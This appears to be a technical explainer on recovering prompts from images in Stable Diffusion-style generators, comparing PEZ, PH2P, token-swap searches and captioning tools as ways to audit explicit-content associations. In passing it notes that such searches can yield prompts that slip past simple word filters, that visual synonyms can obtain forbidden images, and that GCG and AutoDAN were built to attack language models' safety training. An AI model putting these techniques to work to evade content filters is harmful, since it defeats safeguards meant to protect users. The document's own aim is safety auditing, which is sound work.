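# Recovering prompts from images to find explicit-content associations in text-to-image models

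## What it means to recover a prompt from an image

A text-to-image model generates an image from a text description, called a prompt. Prompt inversion, or prompt recovery, is the reverse task of finding a prompt from which the model would produce a given image. Most people who want to do this have practical reasons, such as reusing a visual style they cannot put into words. Some researchers have proposed using it to find unwanted associations in the model. If a search starts from an explicit image, meaning one with nudity or sexual content, and ends at words unrelated to sex, those words may point to a connection that the model learned in training and that its developers would want to remove. How strong this evidence is depends on how the image is produced.

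### From prompt to picture

*Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) uses the harmless prompt "A cabin on a snowy mountain in the style of Disney". In Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator used in the paper, a tokenizer first splits this prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector (a list of numbers). A neural network called the text encoder turns the prompt's token vectors and their positions into a new set of vectors, in which the one for "mountain" also reflects the "snowy" before it. The rest of the system receives only this new set from the prompt.

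Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and makes an image by removing the noise step by step. It follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), which removes noise from a smaller compressed grid, called the latent, instead of from pixels. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the grid in version 1 has an eighth of the picture's height and width, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the grid and the sampling procedure removes part of it, usually over a few dozen steps. The prompt influences the image through cross-attention. Each region of the grid computes a weight for every token and takes in a mix of the token vectors based on those weights, so the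 region where a roof is forming can draw mostly on "cabin". A decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) still describes generators of this kind as the most widely used.

The denoising network learns its job from captioned images. Training adds a known amount of noise $\epsilon$ to an image and adjusts the network so as to reduce the error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, f(p)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

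where $x_t$ is the noisy latent, $t$ the timestep (the higher, the noisier), $f(p)$ the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of the noise. Anything in a caption that helps to predict the picture lowers this error, whether or not the word means what the picture shows. If captions with some innocent word often accompany nude photographs, the training rewards a drift towards bare skin whenever the word turns up.

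### CLIP and what a generator may inherit from it

Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoising network. For Stable Diffusion 1, the developers instead took an already trained encoder from OpenAI's CLIP model and kept it fixed.

CLIP places images and texts in one vector space, which makes it possible to measure how well a text fits an image. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, collecting up to 20,000 pairs for each of 500,000 search queries. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. In each training step, they encode a batch of $N$ pairs, and the training raises the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs. The batch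 size was 32,768, which gives about a billion mismatched pairs per step.

Nothing in this procedure separates what a word means from what tends to appear next to it online. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs were "unfiltered and uncurated" and that CLIP models learn "many social biases" from them. In one test, they had CLIP classify 10,000 photographs of faces using a set of labels that included some related to crime. CLIP assigned a crime-related label to 16.5% of the pictures of men and 9.8% of the pictures of women.

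A generator that uses CLIP's text encoder may inherit such links because it has no other access to language. Where CLIP's training has brought two phrases close together, the denoising network receives similar vectors for both and has little basis for distinguishing them. This gives reason to expect inheritance but doesn't prove it in any given case. CLIP's training acts on a single summary vector for the whole text, whereas Stable Diffusion 1 uses the vectors of all the token positions, so two texts that score alike in CLIP may not have the same effect in the generator. Later models also combine text encoders. Stable Diffusion 1's successor SDXL, for example, adds a second encoder to the first (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*).

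The generator can also learn the same links from its own training data. Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a web collection that CompVis says "contains adult material". CLIP influenced this data too, since *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that the two billion pairs of LAION-2B were selected with a filter built on OpenAI's CLIP. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) documents that the share of nude images near a short caption in LAION-2B varies greatly with the country named in the caption, and that Stable Diffusion's pictures show a corresponding bias. An association visible in a picture can therefore come from the encoder, the denoising network or both, and the picture alone is not enough to tell which.

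### Running the model backwards

Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, give the task a formal shape. Let $M$ be the generator, $Y$ the target image and $x$ a sequence of $s$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathbb{T}$. Prompt inversion looks for

$$x^* = \underset{x \,\in\, \mathbb{T}^s}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(M(x), Y)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a number that gets smaller as the generated image comes to resemble the target. More recent work keeps to this. The goal in *EDITOR* (2025) is a prompt whose image lies as close as possible to the target, and Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEvolver*, ask for a prompt that can "faithfully reconstruct" it.

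The search is hard because tokens are discrete. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,152 of them, so even a prompt of eight tokens has about $3 \times 10^{37}$ possible sequences, and there is no continuous path from one token to the next. One alternative is to ignore the vocabulary and adjust the vectors freely. This produces a soft prompt, which can work well in the model used to create it but need not correspond to any words. A hard prompt consists of real tokens that a person can read and type, so it is the kind needed to find out which words a model associates with nudity.

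The other obstacle is compute. Williams and colleagues estimate that one standard search method would need at least 512 generated images per step if it used the generator directly. Many methods therefore score candidate prompts with a proxy model that needs less compute, usually CLIP, and minimise $1 - S(f(x), g(Y))$, where $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's text and image encoders and $S$ is cosine similarity. A prompt found this way lies close to the image in CLIP's space, but its effect on the generator still has to be checked, because the search did not use the generator. Mahajan and colleagues instead use the generator in the search, looking for the tokens that best help it predict the noise in the target image.

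### Why there is no single right answer

$M(x)$ is random, because the same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, held a recovered prompt fixed in Stable Diffusion 1.5, changed only the noise, and found that the similarity to the target image varied considerably. A single image is therefore not enough to judge a prompt, since it may match or miss the target by chance. Williams and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over several images per prompt.

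An image does not determine its prompt, because synonyms can give nearly the same result and some tokens hardly affect it. Much of what a user types also leaves no identifiable trace in the image. For example, one prompt that Williams and colleagues tried to recover named three illustrators, and none of the seven methods they compared returned any of the names.

To test when the prompt matters during generation, Mahajan and colleagues compared the noise-prediction error for the cabin picture under its true prompt with the error under an unrelated one, "Two dogs playing". The two errors were very close up to about timestep 400 and diverged only at the noisier timesteps, which come first when the model generates a picture. So the prompt mostly determines the picture's subject, and the finer details carry little information about the wording.

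Liu and colleagues conclude that prompt inversion alone cannot reliably reproduce an image, and they also recover the starting noise. This is sensible for copying or editing a picture but would hinder debugging. Their method recovers the noise without using any prompt, and that noise already encodes most of the picture, so a near-perfect copy is little evidence of how the accompanying words affect the image. Someone looking for associations needs to know how the words affect images generated from many random starts.

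### Three different aims

The literature uses one name for tasks with different standards of success. Sometimes the aim is to find out what a user typed. For example, *Reverse Stable Diffusion* (2023) trains models to predict the encoded prompt behind images from DiffusionDB, a collection of Stable Diffusion images stored with their prompts. Prompt-stealing attacks, which *PROVE* (2026) discusses, also have this aim: someone reconstructs another person's prompt to appropriate its style or content. This task has a correct answer, but the answer is less clear in commercial systems, where the text the user typed may differ a good deal from the text that steered the image. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT rewrites a user's request before the image model receives it. In the thinking mode that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes, a reasoning step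 develops a basic prompt before the system generates the final image.

Recovering a prompt is different from describing what the image shows. A captioning program can describe any image, whether or not a generator made it, and a caption is good if people who look at the image agree with it.

The remaining aim is to find text that makes a particular model more likely to produce a certain kind of picture. Such text can look absurd. In the 2023 paper *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues introduced a gradient-based search called PEZ and recovered a prompt for a picture of a surfer inside a wave. The prompt contained "regrann", a non-word that describes nothing in the scene and that no one would have typed. Two other odd tokens turned out to be unnecessary, but when they left out "regrann" the pictures got worse, with a second person or a broken surfboard.

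Only this last aim serves debugging. The words someone typed to get a nude are information about that person. A correct caption of a nude mentions nudity regardless of which model, if any, made the image. A developer learns about the model only from text that demonstrably changes its output, and learns something new only if that text does not ask for nudity. Most papers on inversion do not separate these aims. Williams and colleagues come closest, since they report separately how close a recovered prompt is to the original text, how well it fits the original image, and how similar the images it generates are to the original. The methods that did best on the fit between text and image were not the best on the other two measures.

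### Association and capability

A learned association, in the sense that matters here, is a tendency of a model to produce some content more often when a given word or phrase is in the prompt, although the prompt does not ask for that content. For a word $w$, an ordinary prompt $p$ and explicit content, its size is a difference between two rates:

$$\Delta(w) = \Pr[\text{explicit} \mid p + w] - \Pr[\text{explicit} \mid p]$$

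with both rates taken over many random starts. A model that draws a nude when someone asks for one shows a capability. If it draws one when someone asks for a landscape, and does so more often with a certain place name in the prompt than without it, it shows an association with that name. A single stray nude among thousands of landscapes might be no more than chance.

OpenAI made the same distinction for its own generators. Its post on cleaning the training data, *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, warns that without filtering the model would learn to make explicit images on request and might also return them "unintentionally in response to seemingly innocuous prompts". The DALL·E 3 card adds a case in between, visual synonyms, which are harmless words that a user picks because they will yield forbidden content. A visual synonym differs from an unsolicited explicit image in the user's intention.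 An inversion search that starts from an explicit target also looks for words that yield such content, so it may well return a roundabout description of nudity instead of an innocent word that the model associates with explicit images. To tell these apart, someone has to read the recovered words and then try them in ordinary prompts.

Removing explicit material from the training data can strengthen non-sexual associations. OpenAI found that after it filtered out violent and sexual images, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent in the remaining captions, while "man" was only 6% less frequent. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, and one trained on filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI suspects that the original data showed women in more sexualised contexts, and that the filters themselves may also have been biased.

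### Where the debugging idea came from

In the conclusion of their 2023 paper, Wen and colleagues mention as one limitation of hard prompts that they "can surface harmful phrases or sensitive content from a model's training data". They did not propose using this to inspect a model.

Williams, Schwarzschild, He and Kolter did so a year later. They give two practical reasons for working on inversion. It can give people a starting point for their own prompts, and it could help researchers understand a model's associations and "debug them to avoid explicit content". They also argue that searching over tokens may show how features of a generated image, from background colour to a person's ethnicity, depend on the prompt, even where a captioning program produces better prompts.

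The paper mentions the debugging use as a motivation but does not test it. Its experiments take 100 prompts from DiffusionDB, generate images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and compare how well seven methods recover the prompts. No experiment starts from an explicit target image, counts explicit outputs or tries to repair a model. Liu and colleagues also name "model safety auditing" among the applications of prompt inversion, but their experiments are about image fidelity and editing.

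## Finding a prompt by gradient search

In 2023 and 2024, researchers built several methods that find a hard prompt by numerical search, most of them guided by gradients. Much of the later work instead uses language models to write candidate prompts. PEZ and PH2P, the two main gradient methods for images, are still common baselines. Liu and colleagues compared their method against both in 2026.

### Why gradient descent does not work on words

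Gradient descent improves a set of numbers in small steps. At each step it computes how a slight change in each number would affect the loss, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It can't adjust a token this way, because a token is an entry in a fixed list and can't change by a small amount.

A token's vector can change by small amounts, so anyone with white-box access to the text encoder can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector and use it to update the vector. After one update, however, the vector no longer belongs to any token. An obvious remedy is to keep updating until the soft prompt is good, then replace each of its vectors with the nearest token vector, which is called projection.

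### Why rounding a finished soft prompt fails

Projection at the end would make sense if a vector close to a token always had much the same effect as the token. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that it need not. They worked with the language model GPT-2 and trained soft prompts for five text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. Their loss had two parts:

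$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(p, d)$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the error on the task, $d$ is a text unrelated to the task, and $\gamma$ is a small weight. The second term pulls the soft prompt $p$ towards the token vectors of $d$. The experiment used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the soft prompts lost on average no more than 2% of their accuracy, and after projection their words overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94%. One soft prompt for grading film reviews projected, character for character, to a line of program code.

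When Khashabi and colleagues used correct descriptions of the tasks as $d$, accuracy fell by roughly 1.5%, about the same as with irrelevant texts. So the text that a soft prompt projects to may reveal nothing about what the soft prompt does. They explain that every token has a region around it containing infinitely many vectors that project to it, and that the network's many layers can respond very differently to vectors within one region. The effect was stronger in larger models. Irrelevant text reduced accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 but only 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts were harder to make project to a chosen text, and with four tokens the overlap with that text stayed below 60%.

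Khashabi and colleagues tested only language tasks, so their experiment is limited evidence about image generators. They also searched deliberately for misleading soft prompts, which proves that such prompts exist but not that an ordinary search will end at one. For Stable Diffusion, *EDITOR* reports that the cosine similarity between an optimised vector and its projection often falls to 0.167, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Projection therefore discards most of what the search found. A soft prompt optimised towards an explicit picture could project to a harmless word that has no influence on the picture, and a developer who trusted the result would look for an association that doesn't exist.

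Leaving the prompt soft does not help much either, even when nobody needs to read it. Wen and colleagues optimised soft prompts with CLIP and fed them to Stable Diffusion 2, which uses the same text encoder. They then measured CLIP similarity, the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the target picture and the generated one. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the soft prompts scored 0.420, while hard prompts from PEZ scored 0.677. A possible reason is that the search constrained only CLIP's summary vector, not the vectors at all the token positions. Real tokens at least keep the encoder's input within the range it was trained on.

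### PEZ

Earlier methods for language models, such as AutoPrompt and FluentPrompt, project after every step instead of only once at the end, so their prompt always consists of real tokens. Wen and colleagues point out that such a search can get stuck. If the neighbouring tokens are far away and the steps are small, no single step reaches another token's region, and each projection undoes the step before it.

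Their solution comes from work on neural networks whose weights may take only a few values, such as plus or minus one. Researchers in that field had found that rounding the weights after every update works poorly, and that it is better to keep an unrounded copy in which small updates can add up. PEZ applies this to prompts:

1. Start with a soft prompt $P$, a short row of vectors copied from randomly chosen tokens.
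2. Project each vector to the nearest token vector. This gives a hard prompt $P'$.
3. Compute the loss of the hard prompt $P'$ and the gradient of the loss at $P'$.
4. Use this gradient to update the soft prompt: $P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(P')$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. Go back to the projection and repeat. After the last update, project once more and return the tokens.

As in other searches that use CLIP as a proxy, the loss for a target image $Y$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the text and image vectors:

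$$\mathcal{L}(P') = 1 - S\big(f(P'),\, g(Y)\big)$$

The loss is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. Unusually, PEZ computes the gradient at a prompt of real tokens but applies it to the soft prompt. The gradient describes how to improve the real-token prompt, and the soft prompt accumulates these corrections.

A toy example with a two-token vocabulary shows the difference this makes. Let $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$, and let the target be $(0.6, 0.8)$. The loss is half the squared distance to the target, so the gradient at any point is the point minus the target. Token $A$ has a loss of 0.4 and token $B$ a loss of 0.2, so $B$ is the right answer. The search starts from the soft vector $(0.9, 0.1)$, close to $A$, with a step size of 0.5.

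| | Soft vector | Nearest token | Loss of the token | Gradient at the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.9, 0.1) | A | 0.4 | (0.4, −0.8) |
| After step 1 | (0.7, 0.5) | A | 0.4 | (0.4, −0.8) |
| After step 2 | (0.5, 0.9) | B | 0.2 | (−0.6, 0.2) |

The first step changes the soft vector but not the token. PEZ keeps this change, so the second step moves the soft vector into $B$'s region. A search that projects after every step moves from $A$ to $(0.8, 0.4)$, where $A$ is still the nearest token, and so returns to $(1, 0)$. Every later step repeats this, so the search stays at $A$.

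A bigger step would free the search. In this example, any step size above about 0.83 takes it from $A$ to $B$ in one step, but above 1.25 it then jumps back to $A$. Only step sizes between these values work, and nobody knows the right range in advance for a real text encoder. PEZ is much less sensitive to step size. It still reaches $B$ with a tenth of the original step size, although it needs 14 steps instead of two. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, PEZ likewise gave good results with learning rates (step sizes) from 0.001 to 100, while the methods that project at every step did little better than a random prompt at low rates.

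In the toy case, the search also fails to settle on $B$. The gradient there is not zero, because $B$ does not match the target exactly, so the soft vector keeps moving. A third step takes it to $(0.8, 0.8)$, exactly halfway between the tokens, and the search is back at $A$ by the fourth step. Williams and colleagues found the same problem with real prompts. PEZ "oscillates wildly around high quality prompts", with poor prompts in between, so they kept the best prompt seen during the run instead of the last one, which the published algorithm returns.

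This example is easier than a real case because its loss is a plain distance, so rounding the ideal soft vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ to the nearest token would immediately give $B$. In a real model, the loss depends on the token vectors through a deep text encoder, and the token nearest to the ideal vector may not be a good one.

### What PEZ returns in practice

Wen and colleagues ran 3,000 steps per image on a single graphics card, usually with eight tokens. To avoid judging the prompts with the same model used to find them, they scored the generated pictures with a larger CLIP model. On COCO, PEZ scored 0.677, slightly higher than the two methods that project at every step, FluentPrompt (0.671) and a variant of AutoPrompt (0.669). Its main advantage is therefore that it works without careful tuning. Running PEZ from five random starts and keeping the prompt with the lowest loss raised the score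 to 0.692, a larger gain than switching from the older methods to PEZ.

The prompts mix ordinary words with fragments. From a picture mainly of a campfire and the Milky Way, PEZ recovered "milkyway", "campfire" and "ecuador". The last word might reflect a real link in CLIP between the country and such scenes, or it might be a leftover that contributes nothing. Finding out requires removing the word, generating again and comparing the results.

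Adding tokens to the prompt always lowered the CLIP loss, but beyond about 16 tokens the pictures from Stable Diffusion stopped improving. Wen and colleagues call this overfitting. There is therefore more reason to suspect that an odd word in a long recovered prompt lowers the CLIP loss without affecting what Stable Diffusion generates.

The procedure is easy to adapt. Wen and colleagues limited the projection to a prepared list of keywords, which raised the score on COCO to 0.689. Such a list would also keep non-words out of the result. They gave PEZ several pictures in the same style and got one prompt for what the pictures had in common. This is useful for debugging because a word recovered from a group of pictures is less likely to come from a detail in just one of them.

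PEZ can also take a long prompt as its target instead of an image. It then searches for a few tokens whose encoding is close to that of the long prompt, using a loss of 1 minus the similarity between the two encodings. Prompts of only three or four tokens still produced images with much the same content. This version doesn't use an image encoder, so any connection it finds must lie in the text encoder. A drawback of this flexibility is that PEZ can also find prompts that get past simple word filters.

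### PH2P and the generator's own loss

PEZ never uses the image generator during the search. Mahajan and colleagues wanted a method that depends on the generator alone, without CLIP's image encoder, and called it PH2P after the title of their paper. It reuses the loss with which developers train a diffusion model:

$$S^* = \underset{S}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, f(S)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

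Training adjusts the network to fit fixed captions, but PH2P keeps the network fixed and adjusts the prompt $S$. The method compresses the target picture to its latent $x$, adds a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$, and has the denoising network estimate that noise, guided by the candidate prompt. The more closely the network associates the prompt with the picture, the smaller the error in its estimate. One noise estimate is enough to compute a gradient, so PH2P never has to generate a complete picture.

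The prompt matters more when more noise is added. With little noise, the picture is still visible in the noisy latent, and the network can separate it from the noise without help from the text. A very noisy latent might have come from almost any picture, so the prompt helps by narrowing down the possibilities. The gap in error between the cabin prompt and the one about two dogs was therefore larger at higher noise. Mahajan and colleagues also tried unrelated prompts that shared more content with the cabin picture, and the gap shrank. The size of the error at noisy steps therefore reflects how much of the picture's subject a prompt captures.

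They then recovered prompts using different ranges of noise, starting with the noisiest steps and gradually including cleaner ones. The prompts captured more of the subject until the range reached about timestep 500, the middle of the scale. Adding the cleaner half brought in no new content, and special characters began to appear in the prompts. PH2P therefore uses only timesteps from 500 upwards. This also gives a stronger gradient, because the loss is more sensitive to the prompt at noisy steps. The added strength helps because the gradient becomes very small as it passes back through the whole denoising network and then the text encoder to the token vectors.

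Mahajan and colleagues number the diffusion steps in the order that training adds noise, so their "later" steps are the noisy ones. Generation runs in the opposite order, which makes "later" easy to misread, so noise level is a safer label.

The search resembles PEZ. PH2P keeps a soft prompt, projects it to real tokens, picks a random timestep from the noisy half, computes an update at the projected prompt and applies it to the soft one. It computes the update with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from several recent gradients and adjusts its steps to match. PEZ uses AdamW, a variant of Adam that scales each number's step according to its past gradients, without estimating curvature.

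### How well PH2P works

Mahajan and colleagues tested both methods with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 500 images and five random seeds. On COCO, the pictures generated from PH2P's prompts had a CLIP similarity of 0.77 to the targets, compared with 0.72 for PEZ. On SUN, a collection of scenes, the scores were 0.77 and 0.70. The metric comes from the CLIP family, so if anything it should favour PEZ, which optimises for CLIP directly. PH2P's prompts were also somewhat closer to captions that people had written for the COCO pictures. On BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, PH2P had higher precision than PEZ (0.803 against 0.772) but almost the same recall (0.838 against 0.835). PH2P's prompts thus included fewer irrelevant words but covered hardly any more of what the captions mention.

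They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered:

| Version | CLIP similarity on COCO |
|---|---|
| Full PH2P | 0.77 |
| All timesteps instead of the noisier half | 0.72 |
| Adam instead of L-BFGS | 0.65 |

Without either of these choices, the generator's own loss gives no advantage over PEZ, and with Adam it does clearly worse. The recovered words also changed. For one picture of an aeroplane, full PH2P returned "airplane" and "skies", along with the unexplained "myrtle" and "farmer". With Adam, the prompt contained "flying" but no word for an aircraft. A word may therefore be missing from the result because the optimiser is poor, not because the model lacks the association.

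Other researchers have since partly checked the comparison. *EDITOR* reran both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 images from each of four collections. PH2P scored higher on three, including COCO (0.789 against 0.745), but PEZ scored higher on the generated images of DiffusionDB (0.766 against 0.742). The 95% interval for each method was nearly ±0.02 on another set of 100 images, so the reversal may be partly chance. Still, PH2P's lead can't be assumed to hold for generated images, which a developer debugging a generator will often have to start from.

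Opinions differ about how readable the prompts are. Mahajan and colleagues describe theirs as "readable, crisp". Buchnick and colleagues agree that PH2P's prompts are easier to interpret than PEZ's, but Liu and colleagues call the output of both gibberish. *EDITOR* measured perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable, and on COCO got about 8,800 for PEZ and 11,100 for PH2P, compared with 81 for its own prompts. Such high perplexity is a serious problem if the aim is a fluent sentence. It matters less for finding associations, because real words without grammar can still show which words to test, though word fragments often can't.

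Williams and colleagues make a more basic objection, that a prompt has a strong influence only in a narrow range of timesteps. They argue that the picture is already settled at low noise, while at high noise even the correct prompt produces very different pictures by chance. They therefore consider comparisons of predicted noise too unreliable and prefer CLIP, which gives the same score every time. The point about chance is fair, and the drop to 0.72 with all timesteps shows that the choice of range matters. But PH2P does not compare finished pictures. It adds known noise and measures how well the network recovers it, so individual measurements vary by chance but still measure the right thing. Averaging over more random draws would reduce this variation. Their benchmark of seven methods did not include PH2P, so it did not test the objection.

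### Contrasting two pictures

Mahajan and colleagues also describe a variant that uses a second, negative image. Its loss is the noise-prediction error on the target picture minus the error on the negative picture:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, S) - \mathcal{L}(x^{\text{neg}}, S)$$

The search favours prompts that help the network with a target image and hinder it with a negative image. In one use, the target shows a composed scene, the negative image shows an unwanted object from it, and the resulting prompt produces the scene without that object. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures, with no measurements.

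The idea may be more useful for debugging than for editing. An explicit picture also shows things like a room, a pose or a style of lighting, and a search that starts from that picture alone may return words for any of these. With two pictures that differ in only one respect, the shared content would largely cancel out, and the remaining words would be more likely to describe the difference. However, the search can lower the loss just as well by raising the error on the negative picture as by reducing the error on the target. It may then return a word that merely disrupts the network on the negative picture, and a developer would learn little about the target from it.

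Because PH2P works inside the generator, it also exposes the cross-attention weights. Mahajan and colleagues used them to map the recovered tokens onto the image and found that words for visible objects matched the right regions. For an unexpected word, such a map would show where in the picture its vector has an effect, but not that the word makes the content appear.

### Swapping tokens, random search and a language prior

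Other methods use only vocabulary tokens throughout the search, changing a prompt by swapping whole tokens. Williams and colleagues tested several of these methods on images, all with CLIP similarity as the objective.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which its inventors designed for attacks on the safety training of language models, uses the gradient to shortlist exchanges. If $e_i$ is the vector of the current token at some position and $e_v$ that of a possible replacement, the gradient gives an estimate of the change in loss:

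$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e_v - e_i) \cdot \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$$

GCG makes this estimate for every token at every position, randomly samples 512 swaps from the most promising ones, computes their actual losses and keeps the best. It needs to compute the actual losses because the estimate is accurate only for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change. In the toy example, the estimate for replacing $A$ with $B$ is a drop in loss of 1.2, but the actual drop is 0.2. The estimate for switching from $B$ back to $A$ is a drop of 0.8, but the loss would actually rise by 0.2.

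Random search does not use the gradient. At each step it tries a batch of random single-token replacements and keeps the best. It has to replace whole tokens because, after a small random shift to a vector, projection would nearly always return the same token. In the benchmark it did about as well as GCG, so the gradient shortlist seems to have added little in this setting.

AutoDAN, also developed for attacks on language models, builds a prompt from left to right, starting with an opening such as "Image of a". It scores every possible next token by adding an estimate of how much the token would lower the CLIP loss to a language prior, which measures how probable the token is after the words so far. It then computes the exact loss for the best candidates. CLIP cannot supply the language prior, so Williams and colleagues took it from GPT-2, with an extra procedure to translate between the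 two models' token vectors. Among the search methods they compared, only AutoDAN with this prior produced prompts that read like language. For one picture of a goblin among branches, it produced a prompt containing "character from Magic Treefolk", although no such title seems to exist.

The GPT-2 prior makes these prompts more readable but harder to use for debugging. A word may appear because CLIP associates it with the image or because GPT-2 gives it a high probability after the previous word. AutoDAN can also run without the prior, and a word that appears in both versions is more worth investigating.

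### Access, cost and which model the search tests

These methods differ in what a researcher must be able to open and in which model decides what counts as a good prompt.

| Method | Needs access to | Main work per step | Model that scores the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | CLIP's weights and gradients | One pass forward and one back through CLIP's text encoder | CLIP |
| GCG | CLIP's weights and gradients | One gradient and 512 candidate prompts | CLIP |
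| Random search | CLIP's scores | 512 candidate prompts | CLIP |
| AutoDAN with prior | CLIP's and GPT-2's weights and gradients | Gradients and about 512 candidate prompts for each new token | CLIP and GPT-2 |
| PH2P | The generator's weights and gradients | Noise estimates and gradients through the denoising network and text encoder | The generator |

Over 3,000 steps, GCG and random search each score about 1.5 million candidate prompts, while PEZ evaluates 3,000. Even the larger number is manageable when CLIP does the scoring. Generating an image for every candidate, at two seconds per image, would take five weeks of computing to recover a single prompt. PH2P avoids this because it needs only noise estimates, not finished images. Its steps still require more computation than those of PEZ because every gradient passes through the denoising network.

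PH2P also requires the generator's weights, so it can't be used on commercial systems that only accept prompts and return pictures. PEZ can be used with such systems indirectly. Wen and colleagues searched with an openly available CLIP model and entered the resulting prompts into Midjourney, a commercial generator, which also produced similar pictures. However, the search itself provides evidence only about the CLIP model. Whether Midjourney shares a particular association depends on what it does with the prompt.

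Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 use a text encoder from a CLIP model, so a PEZ search with the matching CLIP runs through part of the generator. But the search also uses CLIP's image encoder, which the generator doesn't contain, and bypasses the denoising network. If the denoising network learned from its own training captions to connect a harmless word with nudity, PEZ could miss that word. PEZ could also return a word that CLIP's image encoder links to nude pictures but that has no such effect in the generator.

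PH2P covers both components that turn a prompt into a picture. It measures how much a prompt helps the network denoise one given image, not how often the prompt leads to images of that kind. A word can fit an explicit picture well but rarely produce one, for instance because it describes the background. A developer with open weights could run both PH2P and PEZ many times from different random starts. Words that recur only in PH2P would suggest that the association comes from the denoising network, and words that recur only in PEZ would suggest that it comes from CLIP's image encoder. A difference between two single runs would mean little, since each run can end at a different prompt.

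## Finding a prompt with captioners and language models

Captioners and language models produce readable text, which PEZ and PH2P rarely do, so most newer methods use such a model to propose words and CLIP or the generator to choose among them. This is usually faster, and several of the methods work without access to the generator's weights. The drawback for debugging is that a recovered word may come from a model other than the one being inspected.

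### Captions as prompts

The simplest method is to caption the image and use the caption as the prompt. Williams and colleagues tried this with BLIP-2, a captioner that connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model. Training changes only the Q-Former, a small module between them that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The language model then generates the caption token by token. Williams and colleagues did not adapt BLIP-2 to prompts and assumed that a caption would mention the subject, the setting and other properties that a prompt also needs.

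Captioning is fast. Liu and colleagues measured 11 seconds per image, compared with about three minutes for PEZ and nearly ten hours for PH2P.

However, captions differ considerably from the prompts people write. *Reverse Stable Diffusion* contrasts the captions in COCO, which are short and name the main objects and what they are doing, with the prompts in DiffusionDB, which are long and also specify style, background and lighting. The generator may ignore some of these details and add others, so even a perfect description of the image can differ from its prompt. One remedy is to train a captioner further on generated images and their prompts. Williams and colleagues cite work by Reade and colleagues, who did this and got prompts very similar to the originals.

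A better captioner also helps. *EDITOR* fed captions of photographs to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the CLIP similarity between the generated pictures and the photographs. Captions from BLIP-2 scored 0.691, and captions from Janus-Pro, a newer model, scored 0.742.

### Keyword banks and recorded prompts

CLIP Interrogator, an open-source tool, starts with a caption and adds keywords that it selects by using CLIP to compare them with the image. *Visually Guided Decoding* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) describes its bank of about 100,000 keywords, which includes artists' names, styles and mediums. Kim and colleagues combined the tool with captions from LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). Adding the keywords raised the CLIP similarity of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures from 0.642 to 0.685 for COCO photographs, and from 0.580 to 0.762 for AI-generated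 pictures from the Lexica website. The gain was probably larger for the Lexica pictures because people who write prompts for such pictures often name a style.

The resulting prompts can be repetitive. One for a picture of wolves names eight artists and repeats the caption's mention of howling at the moon three times. A more interesting result for debugging comes from a picture of the clock tower at Westminster. Its keywords include the name of a former British prime minister, although the caption mentions only a tower. CLIP presumably links the man with the place. The tool can return only phrases from its bank, so it would have missed this link if the bank had lacked his name. A developer could fill the bank with harmless words and check which of them CLIP matches to explicit images.

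*Reverse Stable Diffusion* instead learns from the recorded prompts in DiffusionDB. Its network $f$ takes an image $x_i$ and predicts a vector for the whole prompt $y_i$. The correct vector comes from a sentence transformer $s$, a model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Training minimises the average cosine distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \cos\big(f(x_i),\, s(y_i)\big)\Big)$$

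The target is a vector because a paraphrase of the right prompt should not count as an error. The network also learns to predict which common words the prompt contained. Training begins with pairs in which image and prompt match well and adds harder pairs later. The experiments use four image networks, including Stable Diffusion's own denoising network.

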